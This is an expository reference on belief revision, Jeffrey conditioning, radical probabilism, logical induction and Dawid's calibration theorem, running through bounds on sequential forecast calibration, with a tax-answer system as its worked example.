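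That preference is risky when the world may have changed. Suppose the tax system's database contains the rule that renters can claim the deduction, and the tax office refuses a renter's claim. If the rule is well entrenched, the system will keep it and give up a minor belief, perhaps that the customer filled in the form correctly. This is usually right in a year when the law stays the same. After a change in the law, the first few refusals may be the only sign of it, and the system would attribute each one to some error other than the rule.

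The most disputed principle of AGM, Recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and give up the belief that she had any child. A reliable source then tells you that she did have a child. Under Recovery, you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though your only source for that was the novel.

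### Evidence that may be wrong

AGM's Success postulate also requires every revision to accept the new sentence. This is reasonable if someone has already vetted the evidence, but a deployed system gets much of its evidence from people who make mistakes.

Suppose the tax system has given 10,000 yes-or-no answers that it treats as settled, and 9,800 of them are right. Accountants check each answer once and misjudge 5% of both the right and the wrong ones. They mark 190 of the 200 wrong answers as wrong, but also 490 of the right ones. If the system accepts all 680 corrections, it ends up with 500 wrong answers instead of 200. If it waits for a second accountant to confirm each correction, and that accountant is equally accurate and makes mistakes independently of the first, it ends up with about 44.

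One remedy keeps Success and changes the input. The system accepts only that an accountant marked the answer wrong, which is nearly always true, and then has to decide whether the answer is wrong. AGM does not cover that decision. Another remedy gives up Success, and logicians have developed models that reject some inputs. Levi's program for accepting reports lies between the two, because the new belief enters automatically but may be the one given up if it causes a contradiction.

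AGM uses a ranking to revise beliefs but doesn't supply a new ranking for the next revision. In the 1990s, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that each revision should update the ranking as well, and set out rules for doing so. One rule requires that if a later report contradicts an earlier one, the beliefs end up as if the earlier report had never come. Suppose a first notice states that the rules for home offices and for travel are both unchanged, and a second states that the home-office rule has changed. The system must then discard what the first notice said about travel, even though nothing has cast doubt on it.

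Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions go further by giving each report a strength, so one weak report can weaken a firm belief without overturning it, but several together can overturn it. Credences work in a similar way. According to *Knowledge and Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Levi doubted that there are many general rules for long sequences of changes, because he thought a new context can justify a radical change.

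### Why conditionalization can't withdraw certainty

Credences handle the accountants' mistakes easily, as long as none of them is exactly 1. If the credence in A is 1, then for any evidence E with a positive probability,

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

If E contradicts A, E has probability zero and conditionalization gives no answer. Conditionalization also makes the evidence itself certain, with credence 1. Suppose an accountant conditionalizes on "this answer is wrong", and their credence that the error rate has moved rises from 0.2 to 0.43, as in the first example of Bayes' rule. If the accountant later finds that they misread a receipt, no further conditionalization can lower their credence that the answer was wrong.

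Levi's solution is to withdraw the certainty. His inquirer has a standing plan that specifies which credences to hold given each possible set of full beliefs. When the inquirer removes "this answer is wrong" from the set, the credence returns to 0.2, the value the plan gives for the smaller set. This requires the system to know what it would have believed without the evidence.

The alternative is never to become certain. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, without becoming sure. He proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes the credence in E to q, the new credence in H is

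q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E).

Let H be the claim that the error rate has moved and E the claim that the answer is wrong. The accountant's credence in H is 0.429 if the answer is wrong and 0.163 if it is right. After seeing a smudged receipt, the accountant has a credence of 0.7 in E, so the new credence in H is 0.7 × 0.429 + 0.3 × 0.163, or about 0.35. If a clean copy later shows that the answer was right, the credence in E becomes 0 and the credence in H falls to 0.163. The rule assumes that the smudged receipt affects H only through E, so that the two conditional credences stay the same.

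Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify where the 0.7 comes from, which can lead to mistakes. Before looking at the receipt, the accountant had a credence of 0.14 that the answer was wrong, so the receipt multiplied the odds by about 14. An independent document of the same strength should multiply them by 14 again and raise the credence to about 0.97. But if a colleague who has seen only that document reports "0.7", and the accountant uses this as the new q, the credence stays at 0.7. It is safer for the colleague to report the multiplier, which Pearl called virtual evidence. If the firm knows how often its accountants err, it can conditionalize on "the accountant marked this answer wrong" and doesn't need Jeffrey's rule.

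### Radical probabilism and the martingale property

Jeffrey called his general outlook radical probabilism. On this view, evidence never has to become certain, and rational people need not follow any fixed formula when they learn. Brian Skyrms worked out what still constrains them. His main constraint is the martingale property from the proof of Lévy's theorem, which requires people's current credence to equal the credence they expect to have later. In radical probabilism, this property replaces conditionalization as the test of whether a change in belief is rational.

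Suppose a system has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and assigns probability 0.8 to tomorrow's review raising that credence to 0.95 and probability 0.2 to the review lowering it to 0.6. Its expected credence after the review is 0.88, so it should already have moved to 0.88. The requirement that current credence equal expected future credence doesn't depend on how the review works.

Levi's theory of when to accept a new full belief violates this property. In the rule Seidenfeld gives, an inquirer with k possible answers and a boldness b between 0 and 1 rejects every answer whose credence is below b/k and becomes certain that one of the others is true. Suppose the credences are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. With a boldness of 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, so the inquirer becomes certain that the error rate is 10%. With a boldness of 0.3, the threshold is 0.1, so the inquirer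 rules out only 30%.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows how such a jump can lose money. An inquirer with a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis sells a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. After accepting the hypothesis without any new evidence, they buy the ticket back for $1.00, losing $0.20. Inquirers who foresee the loss could refuse to sell, but then they aren't acting on their credence of 0.8. For a system whose stated probabilities guide other people's decisions, this is a strong objection to rounding 0.8 up to 1 for the sake of a more informative answer.

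The martingale property applies to one fixed claim at a time. In the fixed-share example, after a long run of right answers the learner has a credence of about 4% that the current error rate is 30%. Before the next answer, the 1% chance of a switch raises this to about 4.9%. The learner could predict this rise, but it doesn't violate the property because the two figures concern the rate at different times. The learner's credence that the rate would be 30% at the next answer was about 4.9% all along. Anyone who tests a system for the martingale property, as researchers have since done with language models, has to specify the time the claim is about.

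The property guarantees less than conditionalization does. By the argument about ticket prices, the learner expects its credence in each dated claim to settle, but it may settle at 0.7 instead of at 0 or 1. A system that gives every answer a probability of 0.9 and never changes it also has the property, however often it is wrong. A person also shouldn't always respect the property. If the firm knows that someone will tamper with the feedback used in tonight's update, it has no reason to match today's credences to tomorrow's.

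### Logical induction and its limits

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, brought these ideas to AI readers in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*. He contrasts Jeffrey's view with the "dogmatic" one, on which every rational change of credence comes from conditionalizing on something certain. He prefers Jeffrey's view partly because people also learn by thinking. A coherent system gives every mathematical truth a credence of 1 from the start, so conditionalization can't describe how a long calculation changes credences. Demski's main example of a system that can learn by thinking is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016.

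Their method treats credences as prices. A ticket on a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day the system sets prices, while a separate program gradually proves theorems, revealing which tickets pay. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently could win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. Suppose the system priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30 for one distant digit after another. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sold every ticket would gain an average of $0.20 per ticket, without end. So the prices must eventually approach $0.10, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better.

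Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system exists by constructing one. It lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches every day for prices at which their combined trades could gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The search is far too slow for practical use.

Most of the guarantees hold only in the limit. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent, but the prices on any particular day need not be coherent. If an efficient program can list an endless series of provable sentences, the prices approach 1 along the series, often long before the proofs arrive, but no guarantee specifies when they will be close. The martingale property also holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks to zero. The construction caps each trader's winnings at every finite time, but the cap roughly doubles with each place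 on the list of traders, so for the fortieth trader it is over a trillion dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An inductor could therefore set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the definition. Its evidence is also more stable than a deployed system's, because a theorem stays proved, whereas an accountant may withdraw a verdict.

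Suppose the firm used such a system to forecast whether each tax answer is wrong, and that the outcomes arrived as reliably as theorems. If the error rate rose every January forever, a trader could profit by buying "wrong" tickets each January, so the prices would eventually reflect the rise in advance. If the rate jumped once to 30% and stayed there, the prices would also eventually reach 30%, but the definition sets no deadline. If the rate returned to 10% after a year, the system could have forecast 10% throughout that year and still satisfied the definition.

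## From 1982: why no forecaster can guarantee its own calibration

A logical inductor may forecast a 10% error rate for a whole year in which the real rate is 30%. Accountants would notice this from the results. The British statistician Philip Dawid asked what the forecaster must believe about the possibility of such a failure. *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) traces his interest to twice-yearly meetings at the Royal College of Physicians, where doctors and statisticians discussed how to make the best use of limited medical tests. When they discussed predictions stated as probabilities, Dawid began to wonder how anyone could test them. His 1982 answer included a theorem that he, a Bayesian, found disturbing.

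### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Each day, a forecaster states a probability for an event on the next day, such as rain, and learns the outcome before stating the next probability. All the forecasts come from one prior, Π, by conditionalization on everything the forecaster has learned. Someone then chooses a test set of days. The rule for including a day may use anything known before that day's outcome, even the forecast itself, but not the outcome. After k days, let νₖ be the number of days in the test set, pₖ the proportion of them on which the event happened, and πₖ the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that, with Π-probability 1,

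if νₖ → ∞, then pₖ − πₖ → 0.

If the test set contains every day with a forecast close to 30%, the theorem describes ordinary calibration. It also covers much stranger test sets. *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (Dawid, 2018) suggests the prime-numbered weekdays that follow two wet and two dry days and have a forecast above 60%. The test set must be chosen without looking ahead, because if it contained only days that turned out dry, the proportion of rainy days would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

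The proof uses the martingale property again. For each day in the test set, take the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The forecaster expects this difference to be zero, given what it knew beforehand. Multiply the first difference by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, and keep a running total. The total has the martingale property, and its variance is at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance settles on a finite value with probability 1. If the differences averaged 0.1 forever, the total would grow like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit. More generally, a standard lemma shows that if the total settles on a finite value, the average difference, pₖ − πₖ, must approach zero.

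### Why feedback matters

Without feedback, a coherent forecaster can be certain of being miscalibrated. Suppose the tax system must state probabilities for 1,000 home-office answers before accountants check any of them. It has a credence of 0.8 that the error rate is 5% and 0.2 that it is 30%, so its probability that any one answer is right is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9. It therefore states 0.9 for every answer, even though it expects either about 950 or about 700 of them to be right. If it learned each result before forecasting the next, a few dozen results would usually show which error rate was correct, and its forecasts would move to about 0.95 or 0.7.

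A fixed delay in receiving results only slows this down. If the forecaster states one probability a day and gets each result a week later, the theorem applies separately to the Monday forecasts, the Tuesday forecasts and so on, and so to all of them together. Forgetting does more harm, since a system that loses its results is no better off than one that never received them. The statistician Joseph Kadane noted in a comment published with Dawid's paper that the theorem assumes a perfect memory. Continual training that overwrites old information doesn't meet that assumption.

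### What Dawid found disturbing

Few forecasters are well calibrated in practice, and no sensible forecaster is certain of being so. But a coherent forecaster that gets feedback must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run. Dawid thought probability zero should be reserved for possibilities we can ignore, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point on a board. Miscalibration can't be ignored, so he concluded that coherence might not be the right standard everywhere.

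The forecaster also can't treat a bad record as a reason to doubt its present forecast. Suppose the system gave each of 1,000 answers a 0.9 probability of being right, learning each result before the next forecast, and 700 were right. Since its credence was 0.9 whatever the earlier results had been, the laws of probability require it to regard the results as independent, like tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On that assumption, the chance of so few right answers was less than one in 10⁶⁰. But if the system gives 0.9 for the next answer too, that credence already takes the whole record into account, and the system has no separate credence to check it against.

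Kadane did not find the certainty unreasonable, because he took it to mean only that the forecaster expects to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything about tomorrow's rain except an irreducible element of chance. He also asked what finite record should convince a forecaster that it was miscalibrated, since no finite record determines a limit and a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record. *The calibration question* proposes that a subjectivist may attribute a bad run to luck, but must weigh that explanation against a sense that their own knowledge is inadequate.

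Luck is not a plausible explanation at odds of 10⁶⁰ to one. Kadane's point about the complete prior is better, but he thought nobody could write one down, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery and how persuasive it would be. A computer program does specify a response to every record it can receive, but only because its designers left out most possibilities. Those omissions are usually the reason for its bad track record.

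Coherence was never meant to rule out bad priors. Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated until an odd-numbered day turns out to be dry.

### Is recalibration incoherent?

Machine learning developers routinely recalibrate systems, for example by changing 0.9 to 0.7 for the home-office answers. Dawid objected that recalibration gives one event two probabilities. A good reply for forecasts made in a batch is that 0.9 was the credence before seeing the record and 0.7 is the credence after it. Someone who guesses the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the Soviet Union in one sitting can discover that most of the guesses were too low, and coherently raise the rest. But a sequential forecaster had already seen its record when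 it stated 0.9, so both numbers are credences in the same event given the same evidence, and a coherent forecaster can have only one such credence.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, found another obstacle, which doesn't involve feedback. If a correction depends only on the stated number, and the probabilities are coherent before and after it, then changing 0.9 to 0.7 for "this answer is right" requires changing 0.1 to 0.3 for "this answer is wrong". But if the last digit of a receipt is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, each has a probability of 0.1, and the correction would raise each to 0.3, for a total of 3. In general, the probabilities of n equally likely alternatives must still add up to 1 after the correction, so 1/n has to stay 1/n. The probability of a group of k alternatives must then stay at k/n, so the correction can't change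 any probability of this form.

The proof doesn't cover corrections that take account of the kind of event. A forecaster who overestimates the chance of rain can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the 20% chance of a dry day to 30%, while leaving 80% forecasts of other events unchanged. The firm can do the same by correcting only the probability that a home-office answer is right.

Dawid's objection also has an answer if the system and the people who correct it are different parties. He wrote that the dilemma would be harmless for a "constructed statistical system", such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions clash with reality. The firm can treat the system's 0.9 as evidence, like the reading of a thermometer that runs hot, and coherently have a credence of 0.7 that the answer is right.

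Dawid urged Bayesians to hold their own priors just as tentatively. He admitted that doing so is incoherent, that he saw no clear principles for when to abandon a prior, and that nothing guarantees better calibration afterwards.

When a system recalibrates itself automatically, the corrected number is its forecast, so the division between system and firm disappears. Such a system can still be coherent, because any fixed rule that turns the record so far into a probability for the next outcome also defines a prior: multiplying its successive probabilities gives a probability for every longer sequence. Self-recalibration by a fixed rule is therefore equivalent to having used a different prior from the beginning, and Dawid's theorem applies to that prior too.

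### Adding doubt to the model

A natural reply to Dawid is that a forecaster that isn't sure of its model should use a larger one that allows for the first being wrong. Suppose the tax system's first model gives every home-office answer a 0.9 chance of being right. The larger model gives the first a credence of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 goes to the possibility that the answers have some other fixed chance of being right, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

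If 70% of the answers are right, then after 50 checked answers, 35 of them right, the credence in the first model falls from 0.99 to 0.22, and the forecast for the next answer is 0.74. After 100 answers, 70 of them right, the credence is about 0.0002 and the forecast is 0.70. The system has corrected its initial forecast of about 0.9 by conditionalization alone and has stayed coherent. To do this, it had to place 1% of its initial credence outside the first model.

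Dawid showed that, under weak conditions, if a model contains the true law and its prior covers every parameter value, its forecasts will be calibrated in fact, not just in the forecaster's opinion. A larger model contains more of the possible laws, so its forecasts will be calibrated in more of the possible worlds.

But the larger model is also a prior, so by the theorem it assigns probability 1 to its own calibration on every test set. Suppose the errors come in runs, with 65% of answers wrong after a wrong answer, 15% wrong after a right one, and 30% wrong overall. The larger model settles on a forecast of 0.70 that each answer is right, and it passes the ordinary calibration check. But on the test set of answers that follow a wrong one, only 35% are right, a lasting gap to which the model had assigned probability zero.

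The designers could add a third model in which each result depends on the one before. That would account for runs, but the new prior, like the earlier ones, would assign probability 1 to its own calibration, and it could still be miscalibrated if results depended on the previous two or on the calendar. Dawid doubted that repeating this process could produce a prior that was calibrated whatever happened, but he didn't rule it out.

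### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Three years later, the statistician David Oakes ruled out such a guarantee in a one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). For any forecaster, Oakes describes a world in which the chance of an event depends on the forecast x. The chance is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is larger. Events with a forecast of 30% then happen 80% of the time, and events with a forecast of 90% happen 10% of the time. The chance never equals the forecast, so the forecaster can't be calibrated at any probability it keeps using.

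Dawid's comment in the same journal issue gave a simpler version that doesn't involve chance. The event happens on every day when the forecast is below one half, and on no other day. At least one of these two groups of days grows forever, and in that group the average forecast is always at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency.

The accountant's uniform prior over fixed rates shows how binning forecasts can hide such a failure. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the event doesn't happen. The next forecast is 1/3, and the event happens. The forecasts continue 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2, while the event happens every second time. An analyst who put all the forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6 into one bin would find nearly perfect calibration, even though the event happens after every forecast below 1/2 and never after a forecast of exactly 1/2.

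This alternating record is easy to predict. Vovk (2006) remarks in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that if a program produces the forecasts, the sequence that defeats it also appears to be computable, so a second program could predict it perfectly. Another sequence would then defeat the second program. The construction requires the outcome to depend on a forecast that is already fixed. *Asymptotic Calibration* treats the problem as a game that nature wins unless the forecaster is allowed to randomize.

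A firm can create the same loop by accident. Suppose the system always gets a certain kind of tax question wrong, and an accountant corrects every answer with a stated probability below 0.5 before it reaches the customer. The customer then gets a correct answer if the system states 0.4, but a wrong one if it states 0.6. If the system learns from customers' results that its doubtful answers are usually right, it raises their probabilities, the reviews stop and the errors return. The firm can avoid this by asking for the probability that the system's original answer is right, because review can't affect that.

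### How common failure is

Mark Schervish, also commenting on Oakes in 1985, showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, meaning too many to put in a numbered list, so the problem isn't limited to a few contrived ones. Suppose the outcomes follow Dawid's rule except on the 10th, 100th, 1,000th day and so on, when anything may happen. Those days are too rare to affect the averages, but there are uncountably many ways to choose their outcomes. Schervish also proved that some sequences make every forecaster that a computer could run fail, and that there are uncountably many of these too. He concluded that failure to be calibrated is as normal as success.

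Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) went further and proved that failure is typical in the topological sense. This means that in the earlier game, where two players take turns extending a record, the second player can always force a failure. "Typical" in this sense does not refer to frequency or probability.

Belot's second player follows Dawid's rule on every turn. She ends her turn when, on the days with forecasts below one half, the event has happened at least 25 percentage points more often than the average forecast, or when, on the other days, it has happened more than 25 points less often. She can always reach one of these gaps. If the first player has built up 1,000 days of perfect calibration in both groups, about 1,000 more days are enough. Because she does this on every turn, at least one of the two gaps keeps returning to 25 points and never settles at zero. Since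 there are only as many computer programs as whole numbers, Belot could extend the result to show that all computable forecasters are miscalibrated on the same typical sequence.

Dawid had already replied to Schervish that any computable Bayesian assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which every computable forecaster fails. This follows directly from his theorem that a Bayesian assigns probability zero to its own failure, since a computable Bayesian is one of the forecasters that fail on these sequences.

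The reply is correct but offers little reassurance, because each prior's assurance of calibration comes only from that prior. Under the fixed-rate prior, it is equally certain that the error rate will never change permanently. Belot's result is no better a guide to what will happen, since a long-run frequency of one half for a fair coin also counts as atypical in his sense. Belot again objects that Bayesians have to be certain of success, but adds that a practical statistician has no special problem, because calibration over an infinite sequence is remote from practical questions.

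### Checking from outside

The theorem is useful for the firm's records, which are finite. If the system states a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 answers, learning each result before giving the next probability, its prior must treat them as 100 independent trials, however complicated the prior is. The chance that 80 or fewer are right is then about one in 500. If the accountants get such a result on a test set they chose in advance, they have good reason to distrust the system's probabilities. They must choose the set in advance because someone who tries 500 test sets should expect about one result this bad from a calibrated system. Dawid compared the procedure to classical hypothesis testing.

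Dawid proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that two sequences of forecasts that both pass his calibration test must agree in the long run. If one forecast exceeded the other by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days, those days would form a test set on which the averages of the two forecasts differed by at least 0.1, so they couldn't both match the frequency of the event. For a given body of information, there is therefore at most one correct sequence of forecasts in the limit, though Dawid warned in his 2018 lecture that we may never be able to discover it.

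If a system changes often, the firm could keep an old version running beside the new one and check the answers on which they disagree. Suppose that on 400 answers the old version assigns a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.7, and that 290 are right. The old version's probabilities imply 360 right answers, give or take about 6, and the new version's imply 280, give or take about 9. The result is strong evidence against the old version's probabilities and is consistent with the new version being calibrated on these answers. If only the new version has data on which customers rent, the old one may have failed only because it lacked that data.

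Dawid later developed the prequential approach (from "predictive" and "sequential"), which judges a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and what then happened. Because the approach ignores how the forecasts were produced, accountants who see only ten answers from each five-hour version can pool the versions and test whether the probabilities that customers received were right. Neither this test nor the current version's own probabilities can show whether that version is calibrated, so the accountants have to check its answers.

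## From 1998: calibration when outcomes follow no fixed law

Oakes's construction works because the outcome can depend on the forecast. *Asymptotic Calibration*, by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, has the forecaster pick at random between nearby probabilities, and the outcome cannot depend on which one came up. The paper proves that a forecaster can use this method to make its calibration error arbitrarily small in the long run, for any sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that the paper was rejected many times on the ground that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

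### The game and the order of moves

The proof treats forecasting as a game of T rounds. In each round the forecaster first chooses a mixture, for example 0.6 with a chance of 40% and 0.7 with a chance of 60%. Nature, which knows the whole past and may know the mixture, decides whether the event happens. The forecaster then draws its forecast from the mixture, and both players see the forecast and the outcome. Write n(p) for the number of times the forecaster stated p, and q(p) for the frequency of the event on those occasions. At the end of the game the forecaster wants a low value of

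absolute calibration error = sum over all stated p of n(p) × |q(p) − p|.

This is the binned error from the start of this reference, with a separate bin for every stated value and without the division by T.

Nature can no longer follow Dawid's rule, under which the event happens whenever the forecast is below one half, because it would have to see the forecaster's random draw first. If the forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the event will be about equally common after each, whatever nature does. If nature keeps choosing the event, both forecasts turn out too low and the forecaster moves up.

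Randomizing does not help when people react to the stated probability itself. In the earlier example, an accountant corrected every answer with a stated probability below 0.5, and the rest went out to customers wrong. The accountant reads the number after the system has drawn it, so he or she would still correct answers marked 0.49 and leave those marked 0.51 wrong.

### The minimax argument

Hart found a short proof in 1995. He first assumed that the forecaster knows nature's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices nature makes. After any history, the forecaster can then calculate the probability of the event in the next round, and it states that probability rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values.

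Two kinds of error remain. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) per forecast, or T/(2N) in total. Luck adds the rest. When the forecaster has stated the same value n times, the number of events typically misses the expected number by at most ½√n. The total is largest when the forecasts are spread evenly, with T/N of them at each value, and it then comes to N × ½√(T/N), or ½√(NT). The expected error is therefore at most

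T/(2N) + ½√(NT).

A finer grid reduces the rounding error, but it also splits the record into smaller groups, in which luck cancels out less. Setting N to the cube root of T makes the two terms equal, and their sum is T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, this means 100 values and a total error of at most 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast.

So the forecaster has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, but needs a single strategy that is good against all of them. Having a good reply to each doesn't usually guarantee that such a strategy exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 proves that it does in a game where two players have finitely many strategies and may randomize. The calibration game has finitely many strategies because the number of rounds and the grid are both finite. The forecaster therefore has a randomized strategy that keeps the expected error at or below T^(2/3) whatever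 nature does.

The theorem doesn't specify the strategy. For the simplest explicit procedure, Hart points to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), which he wrote with Foster. To hedge, the forecaster keeps a balance for each value on the grid, equal to the number of events that happened minus the number predicted. Say the balance is +3 at 0.6, which has been too low a forecast, and −2 at 0.7, which has been too high. The forecaster then states 0.6 with a chance of 40% and 0.7 with a chance of 60%, so that the weighted balances cancel. An event would push the balance at 0.6 away from zero but the one at 0.7 towards it, and a non-event would do the reverse. Either way, the sum of the squared balances rises by less than 0.7 on average. If the forecaster had stated 0.6 for certain, an event would have raised it by 2.56. The grid always contains either a value with a balance of zero or two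 neighbors with balances of opposite sign, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.

### How low the error can go

No forecaster can guarantee an error below about √T, because chance alone produces an error of that size when the events are tosses of a fair coin. For a million forecasts, ignoring constants here and below, that is 1,000. For two decades nobody could narrow the gap between 1,000 and 10,000. In 2020, Qiao and Valiant's *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* described an adversary that forces an error of order T^0.528. It sets the probabilities of later events so that the forecaster can't use them to repair earlier errors, and stops when the error is greatest.

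Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, about 1,830 for a million forecasts, using an adversary that chooses outcomes without seeing the forecasts. They also lowered the upper bound by proving that some forecaster achieves T^(2/3 − ε) for a small, unspecified ε.

Dagan and colleagues' forecaster improves on Hart's by misreporting. Suppose the event has happened 65 times in 100 forecasts of 0.6, a surplus of five. If the forecaster keeps stating 0.6 on days when the chance is 50%, the surplus shrinks by 0.1 a day on average and is gone after about 50 such days. A surplus at a forecast value can be removed only on days when the chance is below that value, and a deficit only on days when it is above. They turned this into a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other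 puts a plus or a minus in it, and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The signs left at the end correspond to errors the forecaster could not correct, so a good strategy for erasing signs gives a good forecaster.

The result again relied on the minimax theorem, so it did not provide a usable procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) supplied one in July 2026. It gives the method an estimate of each event's chance, and a second layer corrects for the errors in those estimates. "Efficient" here means that the computation grows as a power of T, roughly T^3.5, which for a million forecasts is over 10²¹ steps. In October, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first numerical value for the improved exponent, 0.662942288. For a million forecasts, this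 lowers the error bound from 10,000 to about 9,500. The true exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663. This line of work has not yet given firms a reason to replace the simpler methods.

### Other ways to measure the error

The absolute error isn't the only way to score a record. Two common alternatives group the forecasts in the same way but penalize the gaps differently:

squared calibration error = sum of n(p) × (q(p) − p)²

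KL calibration error = sum of n(p) × [q(p) ln(q(p)/p) + (1 − q(p)) ln((1 − q(p))/(1 − p))].

The bracketed term in the KL error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequency and the stated probability. If the tax system states 0.9 for 1,000 answers and 700 are right, the absolute error is 200, the squared error is 40 and the KL error is about 154. The KL error is especially severe near certainty, and one wrong answer with a stated probability of 1 makes it infinite.

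All three measures are discontinuous: a tiny change in the forecasts can cause a large change in the error. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a record in which the event happens half the time and every forecast is 0.5, so the absolute error is zero. Adding a different amount to each forecast, too small for any user to notice, puts every forecast in its own group and raises the error to about half the number of forecasts.

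Two other measures avoid this by treating nearby forecasts alike. Let yₜ be 1 if the event happens in round t and 0 if it doesn't. Then

smooth calibration error = highest value of the sum of f(pₜ) × (yₜ − pₜ),

where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes by more than its input does. The function looks for regions where the forecasts are too high or too low, but it can't separate 0.5000 from 0.5001. The other measure asks how far one would have to move the forecasts to make them perfect:

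distance from calibration = lowest value of the sum of |pₜ − zₜ|,

where z₁, z₂, … can be any perfectly calibrated forecasts for the same outcomes.

The absolute error and the distance differ greatly on the accountant's alternating record from the previous section. The forecasts approached one half, and the event happened after every forecast below one half and never after a forecast of exactly one half. Over a million forecasts the absolute error is about 500,000, but moving every forecast to 0.5 would make the record perfect with a total movement of only about 3.3. A user who bets on the event when the forecast is at least 0.5, and against it otherwise, loses every bet. A user with such a sharp cutoff needs the absolute error, since the small distance gives no warning of these losses. A user whose stake grows gradually with the forecast would hardly be harmed.

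The continuous measures are easier to keep low because small changes in the forecasts affect them only slightly. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published a deterministic procedure that keeps the distance from calibration at or below 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T forecasts, or 2,001 for a million forecasts. Because the procedure doesn't randomize, the impossibility that Oakes and Dawid found depends on treating almost equal forecasts as different.

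Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can do better than order √T on either continuous measure. They developed the ideas of the proof partly with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The earlier adversary tossed fair coins, and a forecaster could cancel its bad luck with little added error by moving its forecasts slightly away from 0.5. The new adversary keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts and biases the coin in the direction of that total. If there have been more events than forecast, the next event becomes more likely than not, and the forecaster can reduce the surplus only by forecasting higher still. Its high forecasts are then too high and its low ones too low, which the smooth measure detects. If the forecaster instead lets the total reach √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end of the game, so the total can never shrink.

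### What calibration promises a decision maker

A user can also measure calibration in money. Let L(q, p) be the average loss of someone who acts on a forecast of p when the event happens with frequency q. Then

decision-weighted calibration error = sum of n(p) × [L(q(p), p) − L(q(p), q(p))].

Suppose a wrong tax answer costs the firm $50 and a review that would catch it costs $10. A review pays off when the probability that the answer is right is below 0.8. If the system gives each of 1,000 answers a 0.9 probability of being right and only 700 are right, the firm skips the reviews and loses an average of $15 per answer, when reviews would have cost $10 each, so the error is $5,000. If 850 are right, the stated probability is still too high, but skipping the reviews was the best choice, so the error is zero.

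Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that this quantity equals the user's regret, the amount by which a better fixed response to each stated value would have reduced the user's losses. They also show that if a forecaster's ordinary calibration error goes to zero, so does the regret of every user with bounded losses. In the tax example, the firm's regret is at most $50 times the absolute calibration error. An average error of 0.01 therefore costs the firm at most 50 cents per answer, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what a review costs.

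| Measure | Continuous? | Error that the best forecaster can guarantee | What a low error promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | Between T^0.544 and T^0.663 | Low regret for every user with bounded losses |
| Squared | No | Between T^0.086 and T^(1/3) | Faster-shrinking regret where losses vary smoothly |
| KL | No | Between T^0.086 and T^(1/3) | The same for a wider class of losses |
| Smooth, or distance | Yes | About √T | Little harm to users who respond gradually |
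| Decision-weighted | No | At most proportional to the absolute error | Low regret for one particular user |

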